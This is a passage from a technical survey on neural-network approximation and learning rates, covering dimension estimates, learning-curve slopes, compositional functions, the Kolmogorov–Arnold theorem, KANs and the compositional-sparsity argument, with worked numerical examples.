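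Dimension estimates for the hidden layers of networks are harder to interpret. They typically rise over the early layers, but Schulte and Rügamer point out that the true dimension can't rise, because almost every layer is a Lipschitz map and such maps never increase dimension. In three language models, they found that the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts in the early layers, which pushes the ratios of these distances towards 1 and raises the estimates. For a language model, the exact dimension is zero because there are only finitely many prompts of a given length. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports 20 to 25 dimensions for the paths that hidden states follow while language models reason, but this estimate can only describe how the states are spaced at the sampled scale.

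The dimension measured at a finite scale can rise from one layer to the next. A strip of length 1 and width 0.001 looks one-dimensional at scale 0.01, and a layer that stretches the short side a thousandfold makes it look two-dimensional. The rates also depend on a finite scale, since Nagler and Langer need only the number of cells of side ε^(1/s) that cover the inputs when the target accuracy is ε. Noise of size δ raises the exact dimension to D but hardly changes this number for cells of side 3δ or more. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the cells have side 0.32, so the useful dimension estimate is one made at about that scale.

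### What the slope of a learning curve reveals

If the squared error of a trained network falls like n^(−a), its learning curve is a straight line of slope −a on logarithmic axes. Setting a equal to 2s/(2s+d) gives

d/s = 2/a − 2.

A slope of a = 0.5 means d/s = 2, which is consistent with both s = 1, d = 2 and s = 32, d = 64. The slope can determine only this ratio, and only if the network learns at the optimal rate and f is as hard to learn as the worst functions in its class. A suboptimal method flattens the curve, which makes the estimate of d/s too large, while an easier target makes the estimate too small.

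Noise in the measured error can inflate the estimate of d/s, as a suboptimal method does. If the true error is n^(−1/2) but the measured error also includes a constant noise variance of 0.01, the measured error falls from 0.042 at a thousand examples to 0.011 at a million. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes gives a = 0.19 and d/s = 8.4 instead of 2.

Slopes can also arise without any smoothness. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that must encounter each situation before mastering it, where the k-th most common situation has probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)). After n examples, it has encountered roughly the n^(1/(1+β)) most common situations, and the rest have total probability of order n^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 1, this again gives a = 0.5. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts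 the slope for language models from two measured properties of text, its entropy and its correlations over distance. For kernel regression, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives a slope of 2s/(2s + 1/β), where β now measures how fast the spectrum of the data decays. The slope is 2/3 both for s = 1 with β = 1 and for s = 2 with β = 1/2.

Some recent work nevertheless estimates dimension from published loss curves. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) computes d = 2/α, where α is the exponent with which the loss falls as the number of parameters P grows. For language models, the exponent of 0.076 measured by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 gives 26.3 dimensions, and the later Chinchilla measurements give 5.7. The paper attributes the gap to Kaplan's large models being trained on too little data. The formula also assumes smoothness s = 1 and a squared error of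 order P^(−2/d). Deep ReLU networks can reach P^(−4/d), which would double both estimates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that an exponent reflects both the geometry of the data and the bias of the model, and that its meaning depends on how the experiment was run.

An estimate of smoothness can be partly checked by computing it from two different slopes. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) did this for a family of language models, using one curve over model size and one over data, and the two estimates did not match exactly. The data curve covered only 50,000 to 800,000 tokens. The calculation also used dimension estimates from hidden layers, to which Schulte and Rügamer's objection applies.

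Measuring d separately would, in principle, allow one to solve for s. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) groups the inputs around k centres and estimates d from the slope of a fit to how the grouping error changes with k. This involves no target function, and the paper compares the result with the MLE. But any uncertainty in d carries over to s. If a learning curve for ImageNet had a slope of 0.25, then d/s would be 6, and the published range of 26 to 43 dimensions would put s between 4.3 and 7.2.

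## Approximating and learning functions built from simpler functions

Stone's rate for the squared error in estimating a function of d variables with s derivatives from n samples is n^(−2/(2 + d/s)), which depends on d and s only through the ratio d/s. Compositional structure lowers this ratio by replacing one function of many variables with a chain of functions of few variables.

### The layered model

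A compositional function has the form f = g_ℓ ∘ … ∘ g_1, where g_1 acts on the input, g_2 acts on the result, and so on. Each g_i takes a list of numbers and returns another list. A separate component function computes each number in the new list, depends on d numbers from the old list, and has smoothness s. Both d and s can differ between components. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, motivate the model with technical systems that engineers build from modules, which can themselves consist of modules.

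The running example is a binary tree over 64 inputs. The first layer has 32 components, each combining two inputs. The second layer has 16 components, each combining two outputs of the first, and the remaining layers have 8, 4, 2 and 1. The tree has 63 components in six layers, and every component has d = 2 and s = 2.

A function can have several such representations. The product xy is a single component of two variables, but it also equals ((x+y)² − (x−y)²)/4, which takes two layers. A guarantee holds for every valid representation, so one should use the representation with the fastest rate, as Schmidt-Hieber notes.

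### How errors pass through the layers

Suppose a network approximates every component to within ε. In the second layer and beyond, a component's approximation also receives slightly wrong inputs. Let δ_i be the largest error after layer i, and let C be the largest Lipschitz constant of any component, with distances again measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. If u is the correct input to a component g in layer i and û is the input that its approximation ĝ receives, then u and û differ by at most δ_(i−1), and

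|g(u) − ĝ(û)| ≤ |g(u) − g(û)| + |g(û) − ĝ(û)| ≤ C·δ_(i−1) + ε.

Each layer thus multiplies the inherited error by C and adds its own. Since the error is zero before the first layer, the final error is at most

ε·(1 + C + C² + … + C^(ℓ−1)).

The last step of the inequality requires ĝ to be accurate at û, which may lie slightly outside the set of correct inputs. The network must therefore approximate g on a slightly larger set.

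If C = 1, the errors of the layers add up to 6ε for the binary tree. A function of two variables whose partial derivatives are at most 1 can have C = 2, because both inputs can be wrong in the same direction. The bound is then 63ε. If C = 1/2, the bound stays below 2ε for any number of layers.

Errors can actually grow when C > 1. For example, the tent function T has slopes ±2, so an error of 0.001 after the first of ten composed tents can grow to 0.001 · 2^9, or about 0.5, after the last.

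Components with s < 1 are worse, because they have no Lipschitz constant. The square root has s = 1/2, and near zero it turns an error of 0.01 into one of 0.1. In general, a layer of smoothness s < 1 turns an inherited error δ into one of order δ^s.

### The hardest component determines the network size

A network approximates a single component to within ε by storing Taylor coefficients for about ε^(−d/s) cells. Components in the same layer can run in parallel, so their widths add, while successive layers run in sequence, so their depths add. As ε shrinks, the component with the largest d/s needs by far the most cells. For ε = 0.001, a component with d = 2 and s = 2 needs about 1,000 cells, while one with d = 3 and s = 1 needs about 10^9.

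How hard a component is to approximate depends on its smoothness as well as its number of variables. With d = 10 and s = 20, only about 32 cells are needed. This count again leaves out a constant factor, because the Taylor polynomial on each cell has degree 19 and about 20 million coefficients.

Nagler and Langer prove the general statement for components with s ≥ 1. If d* and s* belong to the component with the largest ratio, a network with N²L² of order

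(ε / (ℓ(C+1)^ℓ))^(−d*/s*)

per component approximates the whole function to within ε. The factor ℓ(C+1)^ℓ is larger than the sum in the error bound above because their proof lets the permitted error grow by a factor of C + 1 from layer to layer.

### What the binary tree costs

Every component of the tree has d/s = 1, the same as a twice-smooth function of two variables. With all constants set to 1, a squared error of 0.01 therefore requires 10 cells and 10^3 examples, whereas the bound that ignores the tree gives 10^34 examples.

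The figure of 10^3 does not include the number of components or the growth of errors. The table includes both for a final error of 0.1, again with 100 examples per cell.

| What the count includes | Cells per component | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 10 | 10^3 |
| 63 components, errors do not accumulate | 10 | 6.3 × 10^4 |
| 63 components, C = 1 | 60 | 3.8 × 10^5 |
| 63 components, C = 2 | 630 | 4.0 × 10^6 |
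| 63 components, C = 2, with the factor ℓ(C+1)^ℓ = 4,374 | 43,740 | 2.8 × 10^8 |

N²L² grows even more for a fully connected network, because it also has weights between sub-networks that never need to interact. The network in Nagler and Langer's theorem can be 64 times as wide and six times as deep as the network for one component. This multiplies N²L² by about 147,000 instead of 63 and raises the last figure to 6 × 10^11. That is still far smaller than 10^34, which leaves out constants.

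The bound depends strongly on the shape of the tree. A balanced binary tree has ℓ = log₂ D layers, so (C+1)^ℓ is a power of D, about D^1.6 for C = 2. A lopsided tree that combines x₁ with x₂, then the result with x₃, and so on, has 63 layers. For C = 2, the factor ℓ(C+1)^ℓ is then about 7 × 10^31, and each component needs more than the 10^32 cells of the unstructured bound. For C = 1, the errors of the 63 layers add up to 63ε, so long chains are harmless if their components do not magnify errors.

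The learner does not have to know which inputs belong together. There are at most 64! (about 10^89) ways to arrange the inputs at the ends of the tree, and choosing among them adds a squared error of order log(64!)/n, which is only about 0.00005 for four million examples. This estimate does not cover how much computation the search needs or whether gradient training finds the right arrangement.

### Deep against shallow networks

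Tomaso Poggio, Hrushikesh Mhaskar and colleagues used the binary tree to explain why depth helps in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016). They proved that, with smooth activations, a shallow network needs about ε^(−D/s) units to approximate every function of D variables with smoothness s to within ε. A deep network wired like the tree needs about (D−1)·ε^(−2/s) units for every function built on that tree, because the tree has D − 1 components of two variables each. For D = 64, s = 2 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10^32 units and the deep network about 630.

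The two figures are for different classes of functions. The shallow network has to approximate all smooth functions of 64 variables, and the deep network only those with the tree structure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a shallow network needs 10^32 units for a function with that structure. For example, a sum of 64 one-variable functions fits the tree, and a shallow network needs far fewer units for it because it can approximate each term with its own small group of units.

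Other compositional functions do require far more units in a shallow network than in a deep one. Composing ten tent functions produces a sawtooth with 1,024 linear pieces, which a ReLU network with ten layers of three units represents exactly. A shallow ReLU network needs at least 1,023 units because each unit adds at most one piece. However, the sawtooth's slopes have magnitude 1,024, so this example depends on the same growth of C^ℓ that weakens the guarantees.

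### How many examples a compositional function needs

Schmidt-Hieber's 2020 paper gives the rate for compositional functions. The roughness of later layers enters through an effective smoothness. For a component in layer i with smoothness s_i, it is

s_i* = s_i · min(s_(i+1), 1) · … · min(s_ℓ, 1),

because every later layer with s < 1 raises the error to the power s. The squared error of the empirical risk minimizer is then at most of order

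max over i of n^(−2s_i*/(2s_i* + d_i)),

times (log n)³. If every component has s ≥ 1, the effective smoothness equals the ordinary one, and the component with the largest d/s determines the rate. The binary tree gives n^(−2/3).

A composition with rough components can be harder to learn than any of its components alone. Suppose the inner component has d = 4 and s = 2, and the outer one has d = 1 and s = 1/2. Stone's rate for each on its own is n^(−1/2). In the composition, the effective smoothness of the inner component is only 2 · 1/2 = 1, so the rate is n^(−1/3).

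Schmidt-Hieber also proved that no method can improve on this rate, except in its logarithmic factors. The class contains functions in which every component but one passes on its input, or a power of it if later layers are rough. Learning such a function is as hard as learning the remaining component, so a lower bound like Stone's applies. The theorem assumes that the density of the inputs is bounded above and below by positive constants, and that each component depends on no more variables than each earlier layer receives as input.

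The upper bound requires networks in which most weights are zero, with about n^(d/(2s+d))·log n nonzero weights when s ≥ 1. The theorem specifies how many weights are zero but not which ones, which makes the estimator hard to implement. Kohler and Langer removed the sparsity requirement. Their fully connected networks have either depth of order log n and a width that grows with n, or a fixed width and a depth that grows with n. In practice one would choose the network size using held-out data.

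Kohler and Langer's construction has large constants, which they say they did not try to keep small. For the binary tree, the width is 196,608·n^(1/6), or about two million units per layer for a million examples.

The logarithmic factors also matter. The table shows the bounds for the binary tree with a million examples and all constants set to 1.

| Work | Networks | Bound on the squared error | Value |
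|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt-Hieber | Most weights zero | n^(−2/3)·(log n)³ | 0.26 |
| Kohler and Langer | Fully connected, wide or deep | n^(−2/3)·(log n)⁶ | 695 |
| Nagler and Langer | Fully connected, flexible width and depth | (log n / n)^(2/3) | 0.0006 |

Similar rates hold outside regression with squared error. *New approximation results and optimal estimation for fully connected deep neural networks* (Tang, 2025) covers a general family of loss functions and represents the composition as a directed graph in which every vertex has a limited number of incoming edges. Yara and Terada (2026) estimate the rate at which random events occur, such as a neuron firing, as a function of external conditions. When this function is compositional, networks come close to the best possible convergence rate without having the structure built in.

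### Additive and single-index models

Statisticians studied special cases of the layered model long before deep networks. One is the additive model, f₁(x₁) + … + f_D(x_D). Stone showed in 1985 that it can be learned at the rate for one variable, n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

In the layered model, the functions f_i form the first layer with d = 1, and their sum forms the second layer with d = D. The sum depends on all the variables but has infinitely many derivatives, so one can assign it any smoothness. If D = 64 and the f_i have smoothness s = 2, assigning the sum smoothness 128 is enough to give it the same ratio d/s = 1/2 as the first layer. A ReLU network can also compute the sum exactly, but the errors of the 64 terms can add up.

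A generalized additive model applies one more function h to the sum. If h and all the f_i are Lipschitz, every one-variable component has d/s = 1, so the rate is n^(−2/3) for every D.

A single-index model is a function of one weighted sum, g(a·x). The first layer is linear, so the rate depends only on g and is again n^(−2s/(2s+1)). In a multi-index model, g depends on k weighted sums, and the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+k)), with k in place of D.

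A product of 64 one-variable functions can have a very large Barron constant, but treating it as a composition gives the one-variable rate, because multiplication is infinitely smooth. If all factors lie between −1 and 1 and each has an error of at most ε, the product has an error of at most 64ε. The error-propagation bound gives the same factor, since six layers of pairwise multiplication, each with C = 2, can increase an input error by a factor of up to 2^6 = 64.

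### Why wavelets and Gaussian processes are slower

Wavelets are short waves of different widths at different positions. A wavelet estimator writes f as a weighted sum of them and estimates the weights from the data. Schmidt-Hieber showed that such estimators can't exploit even the simple structure of h(x₁ + … + x_D), where h has smoothness α ≤ 1.

1. Let h be a wave of length about 2^(−j) and height 2^(−jα). Then f is a wave that runs diagonally through the whole cube.
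2. At resolution j there are about 2^(jD) wavelets, one for each cell of side 2^(−j). The diagonal wave passes through all of these cells, so a fixed fraction of the coefficients are equally large, with squared size of order 2^(−j(2α+D)).
3. Estimating a coefficient from n noisy examples adds 1/n to the squared error, and leaving it out adds its squared size. Choose j so that the two are equal, which makes 2^j = n^(1/(2α+D)).
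4. Whichever coefficients the estimator keeps, its squared error is then of order 2^(jD)/n = n^(−2α/(2α+D)).

For smoothness α = 1 and input dimension D = 64, Stone's rate for a function with no structure beyond smoothness is n^(−1/33), while the compositional rate is n^(−2/3).

Gaussian-process regression is a kernel method. It starts from a Gaussian probability distribution over functions, which the user specifies through a kernel, and predicts with the average function after taking the data into account. This prediction is linear in the observed values Y. Giordano, Ray and Schmidt-Hieber (2022), in *On the inability of Gaussian process regression to optimally learn compositional functions*, proved that for generalized additive functions with Lipschitz components, the squared error of every Gaussian process with mean zero is at least of order

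n^(−(2+D)/(2+2D)),

whatever the kernel. For D = 64 the exponent is 0.508, compared with 2/3 for the best methods.

One of their two proofs reduces the problem to finding a single signal among many candidates. Suppose f is one of m orthogonal functions of squared size r², and the learner observes the coefficient of each with noise of variance 1/n. A linear method has to decide in advance how far to shrink each coefficient. Shrinking all of them by a factor c gives a squared error of (1−c)²r² + c²m/n, and the best c gives

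r²·(m/n) / (r² + m/n).

With m = 1,000, n = 10^6 and r² = 0.001, this error is 0.0005. A method that first finds the one large coefficient and sets the others to zero has an error of order log(m)/n, or about 0.000007. A linear method can't select the coefficient this way, because its shrinkage factors don't depend on the observed values. Barron's lower bound for fixed features uses a similar idea.

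Both lower bounds are asymptotic, and in high dimension they apply only at impractically large sample sizes. The bound on the average prediction of a Gaussian process requires n to be at least 2·(D+2)!, which is 240 for D = 3, about 7 million for D = 8, and about 10^93 for D = 64. For D = 64, the wavelet proof requires even more samples, because it needs at least 256 cells along each axis. The theorems therefore establish that the exponents differ but don't predict how much the methods differ at realistic sample sizes.

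The general lower bound for Gaussian processes is also never slower than n^(−1/2). Giordano and colleagues conjecture that it can be improved, and for Gaussian processes built from wavelets they proved a lower bound of n^(−2/(2+D)), which suffers from the curse of dimensionality. It is not known whether all Gaussian processes do.

Linear prediction, rather than the Bayesian approach, causes this weakness. *Posterior contraction for deep Gaussian process priors* (2021) chains Gaussian processes in the same way that the layered model chains functions. According to Giordano and colleagues, a carefully calibrated prior of this kind, which first assigns probabilities to different compositional structures, reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

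### Components on low-dimensional sets

A component may be easier to approximate than its number of variables suggests if its inputs don't fill the space. A set has Minkowski dimension d if the number of cells of side r needed to cover it grows like r^(−d). A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a smooth surface has dimension 2, and the definition also covers fractals. To approximate a single smooth function whose inputs lie on such a set, a network needs Taylor coefficients only for the roughly K^d cells that the set touches, not for all K^D.

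The difficulty lies in finding the right coefficients. In a full grid, a simple formula turns a cell's position into its place in the list of stored coefficients. No such formula exists for an arbitrary subset of cells. Earlier constructions solved this with extremely wide networks in which most weights are zero. Nagler and Langer, in their paper of February 2026, give the network a searchable list:

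1. A weighted sum maps every cell to a number on a line, with weights chosen so that no two relevant cells get nearly the same number.
2. The network stores these numbers together with the coefficients, packing the digits for many cells into a few weights.
3. For a given input, it computes the number of the input's cell, unpacks the stored entries nearby, and compares them.
4. When it finds a match, it returns the coefficient stored with it.

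The error is of order (NL)^(−2s/d), and the empirical risk minimizer has a squared error of order (log n / n)^(2s/(2s+d)). The logarithm comes from storing each cell's number as well as its coefficient, which takes about log(1/ε) extra digits per cell. Nagler and Langer proved that this logarithm is unavoidable for a single class of networks that has to work for every set of dimension d. If the set is known in advance, the logarithm in the entropy disappears.

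The same idea applies to every component of a layered model. Lipschitz functions never increase Minkowski dimension, so if the inputs to f lie on a 10-dimensional set, the inputs to every later component lie on a set of dimension at most 10. Approximation errors in the inner layers move these inputs slightly off the set, but the shifts are too small relative to the cells to matter.

For example, suppose f is a function of 64 variables whose values lie on a 10-dimensional set. Its first layer computes 16 features, each from four variables and with smoothness s = 2, and its second layer combines the features with s = 5. Then f has only s = 2. The table shows the largest d/s under each kind of assumption.

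| Structure used | Largest d/s | Rate of the squared error | Extra data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness only | 64/2 = 32 | n^(−0.06) | 131,000 times |
| Low-dimensional inputs | 10/2 = 5 | n^(−0.29) | 11 times |
| Layers | 16/5 = 3.2 | n^(−0.38) | 6 times |
| Layers and low-dimensional inputs | 10/5 = 2 | n^(−0.50) | 4 times |

### Anisotropic components and norm-bounded networks

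Yang and Fan allow each component to be smoother in some variables than in others. The sum of 1/s_j over a component's variables, where s_j is the smoothness in variable j, replaces d/s. For a component of three variables with smoothness 1, 4 and 4, this sum is 1.5, whereas assuming smoothness 1 in every variable would give 3. The squared error then falls like n^(−0.57) instead of n^(−0.4), up to logarithmic factors.

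Errors from earlier layers can enter a later component through any variable, so the component's roughest direction determines how much it magnifies them. A component with smoothness 1/2 in one variable can turn an error δ into √δ, even if it is very smooth in all the others. Yang and Fan's lower bound nearly matches their approximation rate when the layers don't get wider and the smoothness bounds hold in the worst case instead of on average.

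All of these learning guarantees apply to networks with a limited number of weights. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the size of the weights. Its measure of size, K, is a product over the layers, in which each factor is essentially the square root of the sum of that layer's squared weights. With n examples, the estimation error is at most of order K/√n however wide the network is, so the theory also covers networks with far more weights than examples.

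The resulting rates depend on the number of variables per component, but they are slow. For a single component with d = s = 2, the squared error falls like n^(−1/6), compared with Stone's n^(−2/3). Each layer of the composition makes the exponent worse, and for the binary tree over 64 inputs the rate is n^(−1/26). This is slower than n^(−1/17), Stone's rate for a twice-smooth function of 64 variables with no further structure. Since the tree's exponent shrinks only like 1/log D, its rate is faster than Stone's for larger D, starting at 128 inputs for balanced binary trees. Huang and colleagues say that nobody has proved matching lower bounds, so a sharper analysis may improve their rates.

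## Whether compositional structure can be assumed or tested

The rates for compositional functions require components that are smooth and depend on few variables. Without smoothness, the assumption rules out no continuous function, because every continuous function is a composition of sums and functions of one variable.

### The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem

In 1900 David Hilbert conjectured, in the 13th of his list of problems, that some continuous functions of three variables are not compositions of continuous functions of two. Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, recounts how the conjecture fell. In 1956 Andrei Kolmogorov built every continuous function from functions of three variables. In 1957 his 19-year-old student Vladimir Arnold reduced three to two, and Kolmogorov soon reduced two to one. For every continuous f on the cube,

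f(x₁, …, x_D) = g_1(z_1) + … + g_(2D+1)(z_(2D+1)), where z_q = ψ_(q,1)(x₁) + … + ψ_(q,D)(x_D).

All the g and ψ are continuous functions of one variable, and the inner functions ψ don't depend on f. For D = 64, there are 129 outer functions g and 8,256 inner functions ψ.

If the one-variable functions all had two derivatives with a common bound, the layered model would give a squared error of n^(−4/5) for every f. But Stone's lower bound for twice-smooth functions of 64 variables is n^(−1/17), so for some f the one-variable functions cannot all be this smooth.

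*The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) shows where the roughness comes from by proving a simpler version of the theorem that does not require continuity. Interleaving the digits of the inputs 0.37 and 0.82 gives 0.3872, which is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, here 0.3070 + 0.0802. This number determines both inputs, so some one-variable function g satisfies g(0.3872) = f(0.37, 0.82). The same construction works for every f, even a discontinuous one, but all the information about f is in g. The numbers 0.399999 and 0.4 are close, but they stand for the distant points (0.399, 0.999) and (0.4, 0), so even for f = x₂, g drops from almost 1 to 0 at 0.4.

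A better encoding removes the jumps but makes the problem no easier. Schmidt-Hieber interleaves binary digits and writes them in base 3 as 0s and 2s, which puts the results in the Cantor set, whose dimension is 0.63. If f is Lipschitz in D variables, g has smoothness 0.63/D. For D = 64, two points must be 3^64 (about 3 × 10^30) times closer together to halve the bound on how much g changes between them. The ratio d/s is still 0.63/(0.63/64) = 64. If f has smoothness above 1, the ratio for g is worse than the ratio for f, because g doesn't become smoother when f does.

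In Morris's proof of the continuous version for two variables, five inner functions are almost flat on long intervals separated by short gaps. The gaps are staggered, so every input lies in a nearly flat rectangle for at least three of the five. Choosing the value of g separately on each rectangle reduces the largest remaining error to at most 8/9 of its size, so six rounds on successively finer grids at least halve it. The final g is the sum of infinitely many such corrections.

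The inner functions in Kolmogorov's theorem can be Lipschitz, as B. L. Fridman showed in 1967, but then the outer ones have to be rough. *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function*, a 2026 paper, uses only addition and repeated application of two fixed functions, which is less than Kolmogorov needed.

### Vitushkin's result

Anatoli Vitushkin had already proved in 1954 that the answer depends on smoothness. According to *On Hilbert's 13th Problem* (Feng and Gartside, 2009), his result is that if D/s > d/s′, then some function of D variables with s continuous derivatives is not a composition of functions of d variables with s′ continuous derivatives. With D = 3, d = 2 and s = s′ = 1, this condition holds, so Hilbert's conjecture is true for continuously differentiable functions.

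According to Ablayev and Ablayeva (2010), in *A Communication Approach to the Superposition Problem*, Kolmogorov later proved this by comparing entropies. In outline:

1. Fix a wiring of M components and a common bound on their derivatives. Specifying each component to accuracy ε takes about ε^(−d/s′) bits, so the whole composition takes about M·ε^(−d/s′), up to a constant for the growth of errors between layers.
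2. Specifying a general function of D variables with smoothness s takes about ε^(−D/s) bits.
3. For small enough ε, the second number is larger, so the compositions can't include every function in the class.
4. There are only countably many wirings and whole-number bounds. The Baire category theorem, which Morris's proof also uses, then gives a single function that escapes all of them.

For D = 3, d = 2 and one derivative, an accuracy of 0.001 takes 10^9 bits, and each component supplies 10^6. If the constants are 1, at least 1,000 components are necessary, and at least a million for an accuracy of one millionth. A composition can still approximate any smooth function, but by the same count, either the number of components or the size of their derivatives has to grow as the error shrinks. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) gives up exactness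 to obtain twice-differentiable functions.

Some functions that resist decomposition can be described explicitly. Ablayev and Ablayeva divide small cubes into cells and put a bump in each cell. Some bits of the cell's position give the address of another bit, which determines whether the bump points up or down. They proved that this target is not a Hölder function of any number of inner functions that depend on fewer variables and are as smooth as the target. The target is rougher than any Hölder function. At the smooth extreme, *A proof of the existence of analytic functions of several variables* (Vitushkin, 1964) proves that some analytic functions are not linear superpositions of continuously differentiable functions of fewer variables. In a linear superposition, only the outer functions may depend on the target.

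### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced, put an adjustable one-variable function on every connection and only add at the units. The functions are usually splines on a grid of G intervals. The theorem's formula is a KAN with two layers, but KANs may have more. Mukherjee and Talukdar repeat an example by Liu's group,

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)),

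which is a three-layer KAN with smooth functions and may have no smooth two-layer form.

The main guarantee is that if f is exactly a KAN whose functions have k + 1 continuous derivatives, splines of degree k approximate it with error C·G^(−(k+1)). For cubic splines, doubling the grid divides the error by 16, whatever D is. The constant C depends on the representation, so it may grow with D. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem doesn't ensure this smoothness, because the functions in the representation it guarantees may be rough. The cubic rate comes from assuming components with d = 1 and s = 4. Under the same assumption, the layered theorem gives deep ReLU networks of fixed width an error of order P^(−8) in the number of parameters P, compared with P^(−4) for the KAN.

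Counting derivatives shows how much the condition excludes. At a given input, the derivatives of a KAN up to order three depend only on the value and first three derivatives of each one-variable function at one point. For the theorem's shape with D = 64, that is 4 × 8,385 = 33,540 numbers. A general function of 64 variables has 47,905 partial derivatives up to that order, so smooth KANs of this shape cannot match all of them for every function. *Smooth Kolmogorov Arnold networks enabling structural knowledge representation* (2024) uses a similar count to show that no fixed shape is universal, but notes that a KAN may still come close to a target near the functions it can represent.

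The case for KANs therefore depends on which targets occur in practice. *Singularity Formation* (2026), a review that favours KANs, argues that most functions in science are smooth and sparsely compositional. The experiments by Liu's group can't settle this because they used five targets already known to have smooth KAN representations, as *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) points out. The KANs came close to the P^(−4) rate on these targets, while ordinary networks improved more slowly and then stalled. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* also finds that KANs suffer from the curse of dimensionality on harder function classes.

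### The argument from efficient computability

Another line of argument tries to make the assumption unnecessary. Poggio and Fraser (2024), in *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many components (in D), each of which depends on at most a fixed number of variables. They argue that every function a computer can evaluate in reasonable time has this property. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a full proof for functions of bits:

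1. Suppose that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, evaluates f in T steps, where T grows only polynomially with the number of input bits.
2. Unrolling the computation gives a Boolean circuit, a wiring diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates, with about T·log T gates.
3. A gate with k inputs equals a tree of k − 1 gates with two inputs each.
4. So f is a composition of polynomially many functions of at most two variables.
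5. ReLU units reproduce the gates exactly on zeros and ones. AND is ReLU(x + y − 1), OR is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), and NOT is 1 − x. A deep, sparsely connected network of polynomial size therefore computes f.

For example, 64 inputs of 8 bits each make 512 bits. If the program takes 512² steps, the circuit has about 4.7 million gates, taking constant factors as 1. The Taylor construction with s = 2 needed 10^32 cells to reach an accuracy of 0.1.

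Compositional structure can be proved for efficiently computable functions of bits. Danhofer and colleagues combine this result with the approximation rate for deep networks, D·ε^(−2) parameters. But that rate assumes components that act on real numbers and have bounded derivatives, while the gates that make up a function of bits act only on zeros and ones.

### Precision, slopes and smoothness

*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) fixes the precision of real inputs. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, rounding every input to 10 bits changes f by at most 2^(−10), or about 0.001. With D = 64 inputs, the circuit has 640 input bits. Higher precision requires a different, larger circuit, so f has no single decomposition of this kind. The argument therefore doesn't conflict with Vitushkin's result.

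The network in Poggio's theorem takes the bits of the inputs, not the real numbers themselves. The tenth bit of x flips 1,023 times as x goes from 0 to 1, so any continuous unit that computes it from x must have a slope above 1,000 and give wrong values near every flip. A ReLU network can approximate the bits by composing tent functions, and taking the median over 129 shifted copies corrects the errors when f is Lipschitz. A small network therefore still exists for real inputs, but its components are extremely steep functions of x, however flat f is.

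Steep components also magnify errors from layer to layer. The AND unit above has Lipschitz constant 2, and Poggio's bound lets the errors in 100 layers of such units grow to about 6 × 10^31 times the error of a single unit. Digital circuits avoid this growth by restoring every signal. The function

ReLU(2t − 1/2) − ReLU(2t − 3/2)

sends everything below 1/4 to 0 and everything above 3/4 to 1, so small errors disappear at each gate instead of accumulating. The composition theorems contain no such step. Their guarantee rests on components that magnify errors only moderately.

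Poggio also describes a "smooth lift", which replaces each gate by a smooth function that agrees with it on zeros and ones. The result is smooth as a function of the bits, not of x. Multiplication decomposes very differently over real numbers and over bits. The real function x₁x₂ is a single component with infinitely many derivatives, whereas a circuit for schoolbook multiplication of 10-bit inputs uses 100 AND gates and several hundred more gates to add up the partial products. A short program for f therefore does not provide the smooth components with a small d/s that the learning rates require.

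### A property that every program shares

In *A Perspective* (January 2026), Poggio makes the broadest version of the claim, that compositional sparsity explains why deep learning avoids the curse of dimensionality, why training is tractable and why networks generalize. He adds that the theory covers all AI systems because they run on digital computers.

Any network that runs on a digital computer computes a compositionally sparse function, including networks with random weights and networks that failed to learn their task. Compositional sparsity therefore can't explain why some tasks are easier than others. Danhofer and colleagues concede that sparsity is necessary but not sufficient for efficient learning. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some polynomial-size circuits are infeasible to learn from examples.

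Tasks can differ in circuit size, but requiring that size to be polynomial in D constrains it little. For example, D^10 is about 10^18 when D = 64. Strictly, the definition applies only to a family of functions with growing D, not to a single function.

A known limit on circuit size does give a guarantee for learning. Describing a circuit of 4.7 million two-input gates takes about 48 bits per gate, 22 for each input and 4 for the gate type. The natural logarithm of the number of such circuits is therefore about 1.6 × 10^8. Dividing this by a target squared error of 0.01 gives 16 billion examples, taking the constants in the bound to be 1, whereas Stone's rate for s = 2 gave 10^34. But a learner would have to search through all the circuits to use this bound.

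Poggio's 2026 paper offers a test. If the theory is right, most weights in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, should be removable with little loss of accuracy. The paper cites reports of language models that still work after losing up to 99% of their weights. But the prediction doesn't follow from the theorem. Multiplying a vector by a dense 4,096-by-4,096 matrix takes about 17 million multiplications and as many additions. Each of these has two inputs, so the calculation is compositionally sparse even if no entry of the matrix is near zero. A transformer whose weights can't be pruned therefore wouldn't refute the theory, though successful pruning would still be informative about trained transformers.

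### What data can show

Every f has some decomposition, so no data can refute the general claim that f is compositional. Data can, however, contradict the consequences of a specific decomposition. Even a successful decomposition would not be the only one, and Danhofer and colleagues list which one a network picks as an open question.

Take the additive model. Choose two inputs x and x′ at random and swap a random subset of their coordinates, which gives new inputs u and u′. If f is additive, then

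f(x) + f(x′) = f(u) + f(u′),

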